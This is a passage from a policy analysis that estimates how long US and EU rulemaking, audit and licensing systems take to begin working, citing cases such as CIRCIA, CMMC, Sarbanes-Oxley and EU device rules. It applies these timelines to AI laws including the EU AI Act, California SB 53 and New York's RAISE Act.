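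These findings conflict less than they seem to. Cato reported a median and Public Citizen a mean, and a few very slow rules raise the mean a lot. In Cato's sample, 167 rules took less than a year, while 40 took more than five, including six that took more than ten. Cato did not publish a mean, but its counts by duration allow a rough estimate. If the rules under a year averaged half a year, those taking one to five years averaged 2.5, those taking five to ten averaged seven, and the slowest six averaged 12, the mean would be about 2.2 years, close to Public Citizen's figure.

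| Study | Rules counted | Clock starts | Typical time | Slow cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yackee and Yackee | Interior Department, 1976–1990 | Proposal | 65% within a year | 10% over about two years |
| Yackee and Yackee | All agencies, from 1987 | Proposal | Median 12 months, mean 18 | 10% over three years |
| Cato Institute | 361 major rules, 2005–2014 | First agenda listing | Median 13 months | 11% over five years |
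| Public Citizen | Economically significant rules | First agenda listing | Mean 2.4 years | Mean 4.4 years with an advance notice |
| Wagner, Barnes and Peters | 90 EPA air-pollution rules | Start of work | Mean 5.5 years | Revisions for years afterwards |

The figures for all agencies come from The Regulatory Review's *Is the Rulemaking Process Really a Quagmire?*, which summarizes another study by Yackee and Yackee. In that study, the rules that the White House chose to review also took a median of one year, and agencies finished about three-quarters of them within 30 months. Importance alone therefore did not slow a rule down, at least after the proposal.

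The time varies widely by agency. The median time from proposal to final rule was three months at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and 24 months at the FDA. Cato found that the median major rule took just over a year at the office that runs Medicare and two and a half years at the EPA's air office.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets workplace safety standards, is the extreme case. GAO found that OSHA took over seven years on average to issue a standard, and 19 years in the slowest case. Public Citizen found an average of 12.5 years for OSHA's economically significant rules. OSHA's rule on silica dust, which damages workers' lungs, took more than 19 years under three presidents. According to Cato, OSHA moves very deliberately because it expects industry opposition, which its rules almost always provoke.

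In Public Citizen's data, rules that began with an advance notice, in which an agency asks for views before drafting a proposal, took an average of 4.4 years, about twice as long as those without one. The extra step takes time, but agencies probably also use it for the hardest rules. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* points out that the data cannot separate the two effects. Either way, a forecaster can treat an advance notice as a sign of a long wait.

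White House review causes less of the delay than many critics suppose. Legal Planet compared Public Citizen's times with data on OIRA, the White House office that reviews rules, and found that formal review took up 3 to 9 percent of the total for economically significant rules. That share excludes the time agencies spend preparing for review and any delay from informal pressure beforehand. An earlier study by the Yackees of 14,495 rules begun between 1988 and 2006 found that reviewed rules were finished sooner than comparable rules that were not reviewed. According to The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness*, review delayed only the minority of rules that were already running very late.

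More recent figures mostly describe routine rules. FR Tracker's *Regulatory Velocity*, a web page that matches proposals to final rules, showed 100 matched pairs from roughly the two years to early 2026. The median gap was 168 days, and 18 rules took over a year. But 46 of the pairs came from the Transportation Department, which regularly issues airworthiness directives, orders to fix a fault in a particular type of aircraft. Some matches are implausible, such as a helicopter directive that the FAA supposedly proposed and finalized a day apart. The sample is too small and unusual to show that agencies have become faster.

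### How often agencies meet deadlines

Scott Atherley analyzed two decades of government data for a think tank and found that agencies missed more than half of Congress's rulemaking deadlines. R Street Institute's *Federal agencies missed half their congressional deadlines* (2015) gives his two main explanations, that Congress sets unrealistic dates and that agencies suffer no consequences for missing them. Agencies met almost 80 percent of court-set deadlines. This difference fits both explanations, because a court usually hears from the agency before setting a date and can punish an agency that ignores it.

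Suing an agency over a missed deadline takes time, and the plaintiff must be entitled to sue, which in practice rules out Congress. Even when a plaintiff proves that the agency missed its deadline, only some courts automatically order it to act. According to Sylvester, others treat the missed deadline as one factor among several and may decline to order action.

Congress also sets many deadlines at once, often for the same staff. The 1984 hazardous-waste law set at least 44 for the EPA (Mastrodimos 2023). The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, called for nearly 400 rules from several agencies. Three years later, by the law firm Davis Polk's count, agencies had finished the rules for only about two in five of the deadlines that had passed.

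But agencies wrote some Dodd-Frank rules quickly. Cato counted 26 major ones finished by the end of 2012, plus 35 under the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. Agencies completed all 61 within about two and a half years of the laws' passage. Cato concluded that an administration can hurry a rule when it wants to. It also warned that hurried rules tend to have weaker economic analysis, so they may be easier to attack in court.

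Gersen and O'Connell (2008) observed in *Deadlines in Administrative Law* that scholars had studied other ways to control agencies but largely overlooked deadlines. In the Yackees' study of 14,495 rules, those with deadlines finished sooner, after controlling for other differences. The gain is small, so a deadline for a contested rule is better treated as a sign of priority than as a prediction of when the rule will be finished.

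An agency may also never issue the rule. In a separate study that linked statutes to rules over 40 years, Yackee and Yackee found that agencies issued binding rules under only about 40 percent of the authorizations Congress gave them. An authorization can permit a rule without requiring one, so a law that lets an agency require reports is much weaker evidence that the agency will require them than a law that orders it to do so.

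### The crowdfunding rule

The Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of April 2012 set a short deadline that failed badly. One part of the act let small companies sell shares to the public over the internet without the full registration that a stock offering normally requires, as long as they sold through a broker or a new kind of regulated firm called a funding portal. Companies could not use the exemption until the SEC wrote the rules, and Congress gave it 270 days, until the end of 2012.

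The SEC published its proposal in October 2013, ten months after the final rule was due. It adopted the final rule in October 2015, three and a half years after the law passed and almost three years late. Companies could start selling shares in May 2016. The SEC had to decide how much each investor could lose, what a very small company must disclose and what portals had to check. It had no earlier system of this kind to copy.

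The JOBS Act also told the SEC to expand an existing exemption for somewhat larger offerings, but set no deadline for that rule. The SEC finished it in March 2015, seven months before the crowdfunding rule. The SEC was revising a system it already ran, which seems to have mattered more than the lack of a deadline.

### The cyber incident reporting rule

The closest recent parallel to compute reporting is a federal duty to report hacking. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law on March 15, 2022. Organizations in sectors such as energy, health care and finance will have to tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, about a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened. They will have to report a ransom payment within 24 hours.

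The statute contains the 72-hour and 24-hour limits, but the reporting duties take effect only on the dates that CISA's final rule sets. The rule must also settle which organizations are covered, which incidents count and what a report must include. Congress gave CISA 24 months to publish a proposal and another 18 months after publication to finish the rule. It also exempted the rule from the main steps of the paperwork review that new reporting requirements usually go through.

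CISA sent the proposal to the Federal Register in March 2024. It appeared on April 4 as *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), 20 days after the two-year deadline. Counting from publication, the final rule was due in early October 2025.

The proposal would have covered an estimated 316,244 organizations, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* (2026). CISA expected it to cost over $2.6 billion and produce more than 200,000 reports by 2033, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2024). Many commenters wanted CISA to cover fewer organizations, ask for less and match the rule to other federal reporting requirements. Matching the requirements is hard for one agency to do alone because other regulators set the existing ones.

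Before the deadline had even passed, CISA was planning to miss it. Its target date in the Unified Agenda then moved again.

| When | Expected date of the final rule |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | October 2025, under the statute |
| August 2025 | May 2026 |
| July 2026 | September 2026 |
| November 10, 2026 | Still under White House review |

Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025) reported the first change, and Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported the second. CISA missed the July target even though it was only two months away when the agency announced it. Researchers have studied targets that agencies set for themselves less than they have studied statutory deadlines, so it is hard to know how typical these misses are.

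In February 2026 CISA reopened discussion of the rule by announcing online town halls for March and April, but a lapse in the department's funding forced it to cancel them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) reports the agency's warning that the lapse would probably delay the rule. CISA held the meetings in June, which suggests that the lapse delayed its work by two or three months. The lapse cannot explain the rule's earlier delay from October 2025 to May 2026.

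CISA sent its final rule on cyber incident reporting to the White House on October 1, 2026. Two days earlier, Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quoted the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements. The White House often clears final rules within a few weeks, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026).

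*CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that OIRA's review was still open on November 10. CISA had just launched a more detailed reporting form, but only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA. If OIRA takes its usual 90 days, CISA publishes the rule promptly, and the rule takes effect 60 days later, the duties would start around March 2027, five years after the law passed. CISA could also give organizations more than 60 days.

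CIRCIA had broad support and a fixed reporting period, and it requires no license or inspection before a company can operate. CISA still took more than two years to publish a proposal, and more than two and a half years after that it had not issued a final rule. A compute-reporting rule would cover far fewer companies, which should make it less contentious, but the agency would have to define who reports, what counts and how the duty fits with other rules.

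### A rule of thumb

The statistics come mainly from rules that revise existing regulations. For a significant, contested rule that creates a new regulatory system, the best guide is how long similar rules took, counted from the day their statutes passed.

| Rule | Statute | Statute to proposal | Proposal to final rule | Statute to final rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdfunding | April 2012 | 1 year 6 months | 2 years | 3 years 6 months |
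| Small drones | February 2012 | 3 years | 1 year 4 months | 4 years 4 months |
| CIRCIA | March 2022 | 2 years 1 month | At least 2 years 7 months | At least 4 years 8 months |
| Nuclear Part 53 | January 2019 | 5 years 9 months | 1 year 5 months | 7 years 2 months |

The median time for these four rules is at least four and a half years, counting CIRCIA as unfinished in November 2026. That is probably a little high for the whole class, because slow rules attract attention and so are easier to find. The 61 major rules under Dodd-Frank and the Affordable Care Act took no more than about two and a half years, though many of them built on existing systems.

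A reasonable forecast is therefore about four years from statute to final rule, with an 80 percent range of two to eight years. Once an agency has published its proposal, the forecast for the remaining time is about 20 months, with a range of one to four years. These figures are judgments from a small set of cases, and a better set would justify changing them. They also assume that the agency eventually issues a final rule, but about one in eight of the Interior Department's proposals never became rules.

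A forecast of how long a rule will take should depend on the agency's record. OSHA's history would justify a median of seven years or more, while the median should be shorter for an agency that often finishes major rules in a year. A statutory deadline should change the forecast by months at most. Even the fastest agency in the table took 16 months just to go from proposal to final rule, far longer than the 180-day deadlines in the FRONTIER Act, a US bill on advanced AI.

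The most likely way to get a much earlier date is an interim final rule, which an agency issues without first proposing it. Of the 361 major rules Cato studied, 22 came out with no proposal and before they had appeared in the Unified Agenda. Many of the later ones among those 22 carried out parts of the Affordable Care Act. An agency with strong White House backing and a legal reason to skip the proposal could issue a first reporting rule within months, so a forecast should give some probability to a time under two years.

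## How long new licensing and audit systems take to start working

After a rule is final, someone still has to approve the auditors or staff the licensing office, and firms then have to pass the audit or qualify for a license. Five audit systems and two licensing systems in the United States and Europe give an idea of how long that takes. In all seven, a government had to build at least part of the system from scratch, though sometimes the auditors were already in business.

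### Company audits after Sarbanes-Oxley

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law on July 30, 2002. Accountants had largely regulated themselves until then. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body under the SEC, to register audit firms, set auditing standards and inspect the firms' work.

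The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave the SEC 270 days to determine that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board was ready to operate, and the SEC did so on April 25, 2003, one day early. US audit firms then had 180 days to register if they wanted to keep auditing public companies, and almost 600 had done so by the October deadline. The board also began limited inspections of the four largest firms that year. The system was running within about 15 months of the law's passage, largely because the board only had to vet an existing profession.

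Section 404 of the act imposed a harder duty, which took longer to start. It requires a company's managers to assess its internal controls, the checks that keep its financial records accurate, and an outside auditor to report on them. The SEC finished its rule for companies in June 2003 and first set a start date of June 15, 2004. But auditors also needed a standard for this new kind of audit, and the SEC did not approve one from the board until June 2004. The SEC postponed the start for large companies to fiscal years ending on or after November 15, 2004. Investors saw most of the first audits in early 2005, a little over two and a half years after the law passed.

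Smaller companies never had to comply with the auditor's part. The SEC postponed their deadline six times, moving it from April 2005 to June 2010. In July 2010, seven years after the SEC first set a deadline, Congress exempted them permanently.

### The Pentagon's contractor audits

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is a Pentagon program for checking that suppliers protect sensitive data. Suppliers that handle certain unclassified information already had to meet 110 security requirements, but they assessed their own compliance, and in 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that they did not consistently meet the requirements. The Pentagon began work on CMMC in early 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisitions* (2020), and Congress ordered a framework that December. Private firms would assess suppliers every three years, and an accreditation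 body, now called The Cyber AB, would authorize those firms.

The Pentagon issued an interim rule in September 2020 that would have required certification in all relevant contracts from October 2025. Small suppliers objected to the cost, and in November 2021 it cut the program back. Its chief information security officer said that as few as 40,000 companies might need an outside assessment, down from an initial projection of 300,000 (FedScoop, 2021). The estimate later rose to 76,598 of the 221,286 companies in the program (Kathuria, Kanu and colleagues, 2024).

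The redesign needed two new rules, and the Pentagon published the one establishing the program in October 2024 and the one putting it into contracts in September 2025. The second rule took effect on November 10, 2025, and started a three-year rollout, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Suppliers would assess themselves in the first year. Outside assessments would become a general requirement on November 10, 2026, and the last phase would begin in November 2028.

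On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended outside assessments four months before they were due. In its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the Department of War blamed "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens" and promised a 60-day review. Self-assessments stayed in place. Cohen Seglias' *The Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* describes a memo that also told officials to remove outside assessments from contracts and solicitations that already required them.

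The review drew over 1,100 responses, and more than half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force running the review had outlined short- and medium-term changes by late October. Almost seven years after Congress ordered the program, the general requirement to pass an outside assessment had no start date.

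### Europe's device assessors

The European Union relies on private companies called notified bodies, rather than an agency like the FDA, to assess all but the lowest-risk medical devices before sale. National governments designate and supervise these companies. After a scandal over breast implants filled with industrial silicone, the EU adopted a stricter Medical Device Regulation in April 2017, due to apply from May 26, 2020.

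The regulation required every notified body to qualify again under tougher standards. Bodies could apply from November 2017, and national and EU experts jointly assessed each application. The first body qualified in January 2019, 14 months after applications opened, and issued its first certificate later that year. By spring 2020, about a dozen had qualified, compared with more than 50 under the old law.

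In April 2020 the EU postponed the regulation by a year because of the pandemic, which also gave the notified bodies more time. About 20 of them had qualified when the regulation began to apply in May 2021. Makers of older devices could keep selling them under their old certificates until May 2024 at the latest, so most of the certification work remained. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and the notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, while about 17,000 old certificates were due to expire in the first five months of 2024.

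In March 2023, the EU extended the deadline for older devices because the original date would have kept devices out of hospitals. The new deadlines are the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. To qualify, a manufacturer generally had to apply to a notified body by May 2024 and sign an agreement with one by that September, which kept companies from treating the extension as a reason to wait. If the dates hold, the regulation will have taken more than eleven years to cover every device.

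### Audits without accredited auditors

New York City's Local Law 144 became law in December 2021. It bars employers from using an automated tool to screen job candidates unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The requirement was due to start on January 1, 2023.

The city's consumer and worker protection department proposed rules in September 2022, revised them that December after many comments, and finalized them in April 2023. It postponed enforcement twice, first to April 15 and then to July 5, 2023. The delay came from defining which tools the law covered and how to calculate bias. The city did not have to set up an accreditation scheme, because any auditor who met its independence test could do the work.

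That saved time, but the duty had little visible effect. Researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the research institute Data & Society checked 391 employers' websites in early 2024 and found audit results on 18. Some of the other employers may not have used a covered tool. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, so outsiders cannot easily tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

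The EU's Digital Services Act, signed in October 2022, requires annual independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines. The European Commission named the first 19 in April 2023, including Facebook, TikTok and Google Search, and their main duties began four months later. They had a year from then to complete the first audit. They finished by August 2024, 22 months after the law was signed, and published the reports that autumn.

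The EU did not postpone any of these dates. There were few clients, they could afford the fees, and large accounting and consulting firms were ready to take the work. The law requires auditors to be independent and expert, but they do not need accreditation. The Commission adopted its detailed audit rules only in October 2023, two months into the period the first audits covered, so auditors had to judge some of the early months against methods that did not exist yet.

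### Licenses for rockets and stablecoins

To launch a private rocket from Texas in 1982, Space Services had to get clearance from several federal agencies, including the State Department, which treated the launch as an arms export. The Commercial Space Launch Act of October 1984 put the Transportation Department in charge and gave it 180 days to decide on an application. The department issued interim licensing rules in February 1986 and final ones in April 1988. Space Services carried out the first licensed launch in March 1989.

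Regulation accounted for only part of those four and a half years. Until 1986 NASA carried commercial satellites on the space shuttle at prices that private rockets could not easily match. After the shuttle Challenger exploded that January, President Reagan took most commercial satellites off the shuttle, and rocket makers gained a market. The interim rules were ready three years before the first licensed launch, so measuring regulatory speed by the launch date would count a shortage of customers as regulatory delay.

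The newest licensing system covers stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The GENIUS Act of July 18, 2025 allows only licensed companies, called permitted payment stablecoin issuers, to issue them in the United States. Congress gave regulators one year to write the rules. It set the law to take effect 18 months after enactment or 120 days after the main federal regulators issued final rules, whichever came first.

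The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, released its final rule on October 21, 2026, three months after the one-year deadline. In August, banking regulators were still hurrying to finish before January, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Races the Clock to Finish GENIUS Act Stablecoin Rules* (2026). According to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026), the rule covers reserves, redemption, audits and applications, but the agency left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule that it will write with the Treasury.

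The act still starts on January 18, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *GENIUS Act Sets Jan. 18, 2027, Start for Payment Stablecoin Issuer Regime* (2026). If regulators had met their deadline, it could have started by mid-November 2026, so the missed deadline delayed the start by about two months at most. The delay mainly left issuers less time to prepare. They have 89 days between the OCC's rule and the act's start, but a regulator may take 120 days to decide on a complete application. An issuer that waited for the final rule before applying could therefore still be waiting for a decision when the ban on unlicensed issuing begins. Congress anticipated this and let regulators waive the requirements for up to a year for certain issuers with applications pending on that date.

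### Which stage took longest

All durations below count from the date of the law.

| System | Law | Main rules final | First auditors or office ready | Duty begins | First audit or license | Postponements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley internal-control audits | July 2002 | 10 months for companies, 23 for auditors | 15 months | 2 years 4 months for large companies | About 2 years 7 months | One for large companies; six for small ones, then exemption |
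| CMMC outside assessments | Dec 2019 | 5 years 9 months | About 1 year 6 months | Suspended after 6 years 7 months | About 5 years | One, then suspension |
| EU device certificates | April 2017 | In the law itself | 1 year 9 months | 4 years 2 months for new devices | About 2 years 5 months | One for new devices, another for older ones |
| New York City bias audits | Dec 2021 | 1 year 4 months | No accreditation | 1 year 7 months | By 1 year 7 months | Two |
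| Digital Services Act audits | Oct 2022 | 1 year | No accreditation | 10 months for main duties | 1 year 10 months | None |
| Space launch licenses | Oct 1984 | 3 years 5 months (interim rules 1 year 4 months) | Existing department | Set by the statute | 4 years 5 months (first launch) | None |
| GENIUS Act licenses | July 2025 | 1 year 3 months (OCC) | Existing regulators | 1 year 6 months (scheduled) | 2027 at the earliest | None |

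Across seven prominent cases, the median time from law to first audit or license is about two and a half years, however the GENIUS Act turns out. The cases differ in almost every respect, so this figure is only a little better than a guess. It also covers only the time to a first result, and full implementation can take much longer. Europe issued its first certificate under its new device rules in 2019 and won't finish moving older devices to those rules until at least the end of 2028.

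Rule-writing was the slowest stage for CMMC, the New York law and the GENIUS Act. For European devices, the main obstacle was approving enough assessors and clearing their backlog. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, much of the time went to company preparation and waiting for an auditing standard. The Digital Services Act audits had to cover a year of conduct, so most of their delay was deliberate.

Governments postponed the main date for four of the five audit systems but for neither of the two licensing systems. Two of those four, CMMC and the small-company part of Sarbanes-Oxley, ended in suspension or exemption. This suggests that the first announced date for a new audit duty will more likely than not be postponed, and that there is a real chance some of the firms covered will never have to comply.

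The two licensing systems started on schedule for reasons that may not apply to AI. Congress set the stablecoin date in the statute, so late rules could not delay it, and existing agencies could handle the applications. The launch law had so few applicants that nobody needed more time.

### The auditor bottleneck

A government can't sensibly require every firm to pass an audit until there are enough qualified auditors to examine them all, because firms that are ready to comply would lose business while they wait. The number of years needed to audit every firm once is roughly the number of firms divided by the total number of audits that auditors can finish in a year.

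Each CMMC assessment takes a lead assessor, a second assessor and a third who checks quality. *The Numbers Behind CMMC Assessment Capacity*, published by Summit 7, a company that helps contractors comply, counts 766 certified assessors in April 2026, enough for about 255 teams. If each team did one assessment a week, together they could complete about 12,240 a year. Assessing all 76,598 companies once would take a little over six years, but each certificate lasts only three. Keeping every company certified would require about 25,500 assessments a year, which would take roughly 1,600 assessors.

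The program could plausibly have reached the 1,600 assessors it needed. GAO reports 633 assessors in December 2025, and there were 766 four months later. At that growth rate, the number would have reached 1,600 around mid-2028, shortly before the rollout was due to end. But the 1,600 figure assumes that every assessor works full-time on assessments and that each team finishes one a week. If teams worked at half that speed, the program would need 3,200 assessors and, at the same growth rate, could not have had them until well into the 2030s.

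When explaining the suspension of the cyber audit rule, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, compared more than 100,000 companies with roughly 100 accredited assessors and said "the math just simply doesn't math" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*). The 100 are assessment firms, though, and each can employ many assessors. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, counted 103 such firms in May 2026.

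Summit 7 disputes that a shortage of assessors was holding the program back. Suppliers earned 207 certificates in July 2026, less than half of the 433 assessments that it cautiously estimated assessors could do that month (Summit 7's *Are There Really Too Few CMMC Assessors*). The company sells compliance services and so benefits if the audits go ahead, but the spare capacity makes a long line of suppliers ready for assessment unlikely. Some suppliers may have held back after the Pentagon suspended the requirement in mid-July, but only about 1,240 companies had earned a certificate by the end of April. *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026) describes a 2025 survey in which 1 percent of contractors felt fully prepared.

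Both sides can be right, because whether assessors are in short supply depends on when suppliers apply. Most suppliers were not ready, or saw no reason to pay until the duty was about to take effect. A rush just before the deadline would have overwhelmed assessors who were half idle in July. Europe's device makers also tended to wait, so the 2023 extension set a deadline for applying.

Adding auditors is slow because they need approval too. Before a firm could assess others for CMMC, Pentagon staff had to assess it and The Cyber AB had to authorize it. In December 2025, 92 firms had completed both steps, 14 had passed the assessment but lacked authorization, and another 14 were waiting to be assessed. A lead assessor needs at least five years in cybersecurity, five in management and three in auditing. Faster approval can also mean weaker checks. The DoD Inspector General (2025) reviewed 11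 authorized firms and found that The Cyber AB had authorized four without verifying that their quality-control leads were certified.

Uncertainty about the date makes the shortage worse. An assessment firm has to hire and train people before it has customers, and it earns the money back only if the government keeps its word. When the Pentagon shrank the program in 2021, the accreditation body's chief executive warned that the market for assessors could collapse. After the 2026 suspension, the head of one assessment firm said that building the firm had taken a "huge investment" that might not pay off (Alspach 2026, *CMMC*). Each postponement gives auditors a reason to leave or not to start, which makes the next date harder to meet.

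GAO reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon had no documented approach to a shortage of assessors because officials considered it outside the department's control. They expected to waive the requirement for particular contracts if there were too few assessors. GAO replied that frequent waivers could undermine the program's purpose, and the department accepted its recommendation to plan for such risks. Four months later, the department suspended the outside assessments.

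Some design choices avoid the bottleneck. Sarbanes-Oxley relied on a profession that already existed, and the first round of Digital Services Act audits covered only 19 services. A government can also start with the largest firms, as the SEC did, or tie the start date to the number of qualified auditors instead of fixing it in advance. New York City did not require auditors to be accredited, which removed the wait but left the city with little assurance about who was doing the audits.

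An AI audit duty limited to developers of the most advanced models would cover perhaps a dozen companies, so a backlog like CMMC's is unlikely. A shortage of independent experts is a bigger risk, because many people who know how to test such models work for the developers or hope to sell services to them. The independent verification organizations that some US bills would license also could not start work until a regulator had decided what counts as competent and independent. A duty that covered every company using AI in hiring or lending would need thousands of auditors, and its timetable would probably be closer to the one for medical devices.

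## How long AI rules have taken so far

Governments have proposed rules aimed specifically at AI since at least 2020, and some of those rules now bind companies. These rules are the closest precedents for forecasting how long future AI rules will take, but there are few of them. Dates in the table after early December 2026 are scheduled and could still change.

| Instrument | Proposed | Enacted or issued | First duty | Enforcement | Changes to the timetable |
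|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 13, 2024 | August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2026 | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | June 13, 2024 | December 2, 2027 | December 2, 2027 | Postponed 16 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk products | April 2021 | June 13, 2024 | August 2, 2028 | August 2, 2028 | Postponed 12 months |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | None |
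| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | Postponed about 9 months |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2025–2026 session | July 2026 | January 2027, audits January 2028 | Not before January 2027 | None |
| Colorado AI Act | April 2024 | May 17, 2024 | January 2027 | Not before January 2027 | Postponed twice, 11 months in all |
| China's generative AI measures | April 11, 2023 | July 2023 | August 15, 2023 | August 15, 2023 | None |
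| South Korea's AI Basic Act | First bills 2020 | January 21, 2025 | January 22, 2026 | Fines from 2027 at the earliest | Grace period for fines |
| US compute survey | None | Order of October 30, 2023 | January 26, 2024 | January 26, 2024 | Order revoked January 20, 2025 |
| US compute-reporting rule | September 11, 2024 | Never | Never | Never | Order revoked January 20, 2025 |
| US cloud-customer rule | January 29, 2024 | Not yet, under an order of January 19, 2021 | None | None | Unfinished |
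| White House accord | None | September 29, 2026 | December 31, 2026 | None, voluntary | None |

### Two timetables in one European law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and legislators adopted it a little over three years later. It entered into force on August 1, 2024, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, but its rules apply in stages. Bans on practices such as social scoring applied from February 2025. Duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, applied from August 2, 2025, as scheduled.

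The 2021 proposal contained no duties for developers of large models. Legislators added them during negotiations and agreed on a compute threshold only in December 2023. The duty to report large models took effect four years and three months after the proposal, but only 20 months after the agreement on the threshold.

The code of practice, which describes how these developers can comply, was due in early May 2025 but came out on July 10, about three weeks before their duties began. The duties still started on time, partly because the Commission could not yet fine anyone. Its AI Office spent the first year in what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

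On August 2, 2026, the office gained the power to demand information and model access, require safeguards, impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover and have a model withdrawn from the market. The Commission announced this in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so even the part of the law that kept to its schedule is not yet fully in force.

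The high-risk rules went differently. They cover AI used in sensitive decisions, such as hiring, credit and policing, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Developers must manage risks, document their systems and, in some cases, pass an outside assessment. Under the Commission's original *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for sensitive uses would have started in August 2026 and the roll-out would have ended in August 2027.

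Legislators moved those dates, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), because the technical standards for developers were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise them. Companies would have had to comply without knowing what compliance required, at a cost that legislators judged too high. The rules for sensitive uses now start on December 2, 2027, and those for products on August 2, 2028.

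The postponement was quick. The Commission proposed it on November 19, 2025, in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The European Parliament adopted the agreed text on June 16, 2026, and it entered into force on July 27, six days before the rules for sensitive uses were originally due to start. A company that had planned around the published law would not have known for eight months whether to finish its preparations.

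The state of the standards was a better guide to the delay than official assurances. In early July 2025, a Commission spokesperson ruled out any pause or grace period, although the European standards bodies had already missed their April 2025 deadline to finish the standards. The Commission proposed a delay four and a half months after that statement.

Some systems will stay outside the high-risk rules for even longer. A system already on the market when the rules start has to meet them only if its design changes significantly. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, lists August 2030 as the deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities use. Its last date, for AI in certain large EU databases, is the end of 2030, more than nine and a half years after the proposal.

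### Four American states

California's SB 53 became binding three months after it was signed, faster than any other statute in the table. It applies to developers of frontier models, defined as models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and all frontier developers must report serious safety incidents to the state. Because the law itself specifies these duties, no agency had to write a rule first.

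That speed depended on an earlier failed bill. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which was stricter than SB 53, in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. It would have required annual outside audits from 2026. Counting from that bill's introduction, California took 23 months to impose any duty on frontier developers, and it still does not require the audits, which SB 53 leaves out. The state is still deciding how SB 53 works in practice. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists questions that remained open a year after passage, including how detailed the published plans should be and how the state should sort incident reports.

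New York agreed to postpone its RAISE Act before the law took effect. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The signed version would have taken effect 90 days later, in March 2026. The amendment to the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced the whole text with one closer to California's law and moved the effective date to January 1, 2027.

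Early versions of the New York bill also required annual outside audits. Under the amended law, a large developer only has to describe how it uses third parties to assess risks. The amendment also added a requirement close to registration. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with a new state office, and failing to file costs $1,000 a day. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and the office does not judge whether the model is safe. The office must prescribe the form, so this one part of the law depends on the office being ready in time.

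Illinois is the only one of the three states that kept an audit requirement. SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect in January 2027, and its audits are due to begin in January 2028, about 18 months after signature. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. The audit schedule is faster than those of new audit and licensing systems in other fields, which typically took roughly two and a half years to produce a first result. Governments postponed four of the five audit systems described earlier, so the audit date is less reliable than the January 2027 start.

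Colorado's law covers automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Lawmakers passed it four weeks after introducing it in April 2024, and Governor Jared Polis signed it while publicly urging them to improve it. It was due to start in February 2026, but in August 2025 lawmakers moved the start to June 30, 2026, and in May 2026 they replaced the act with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. The duties were in the statute from the beginning, so no agency caused the delay. Companies and the governor objected to the contents, and the legislature kept moving the date while it argued over them.

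### China and South Korea

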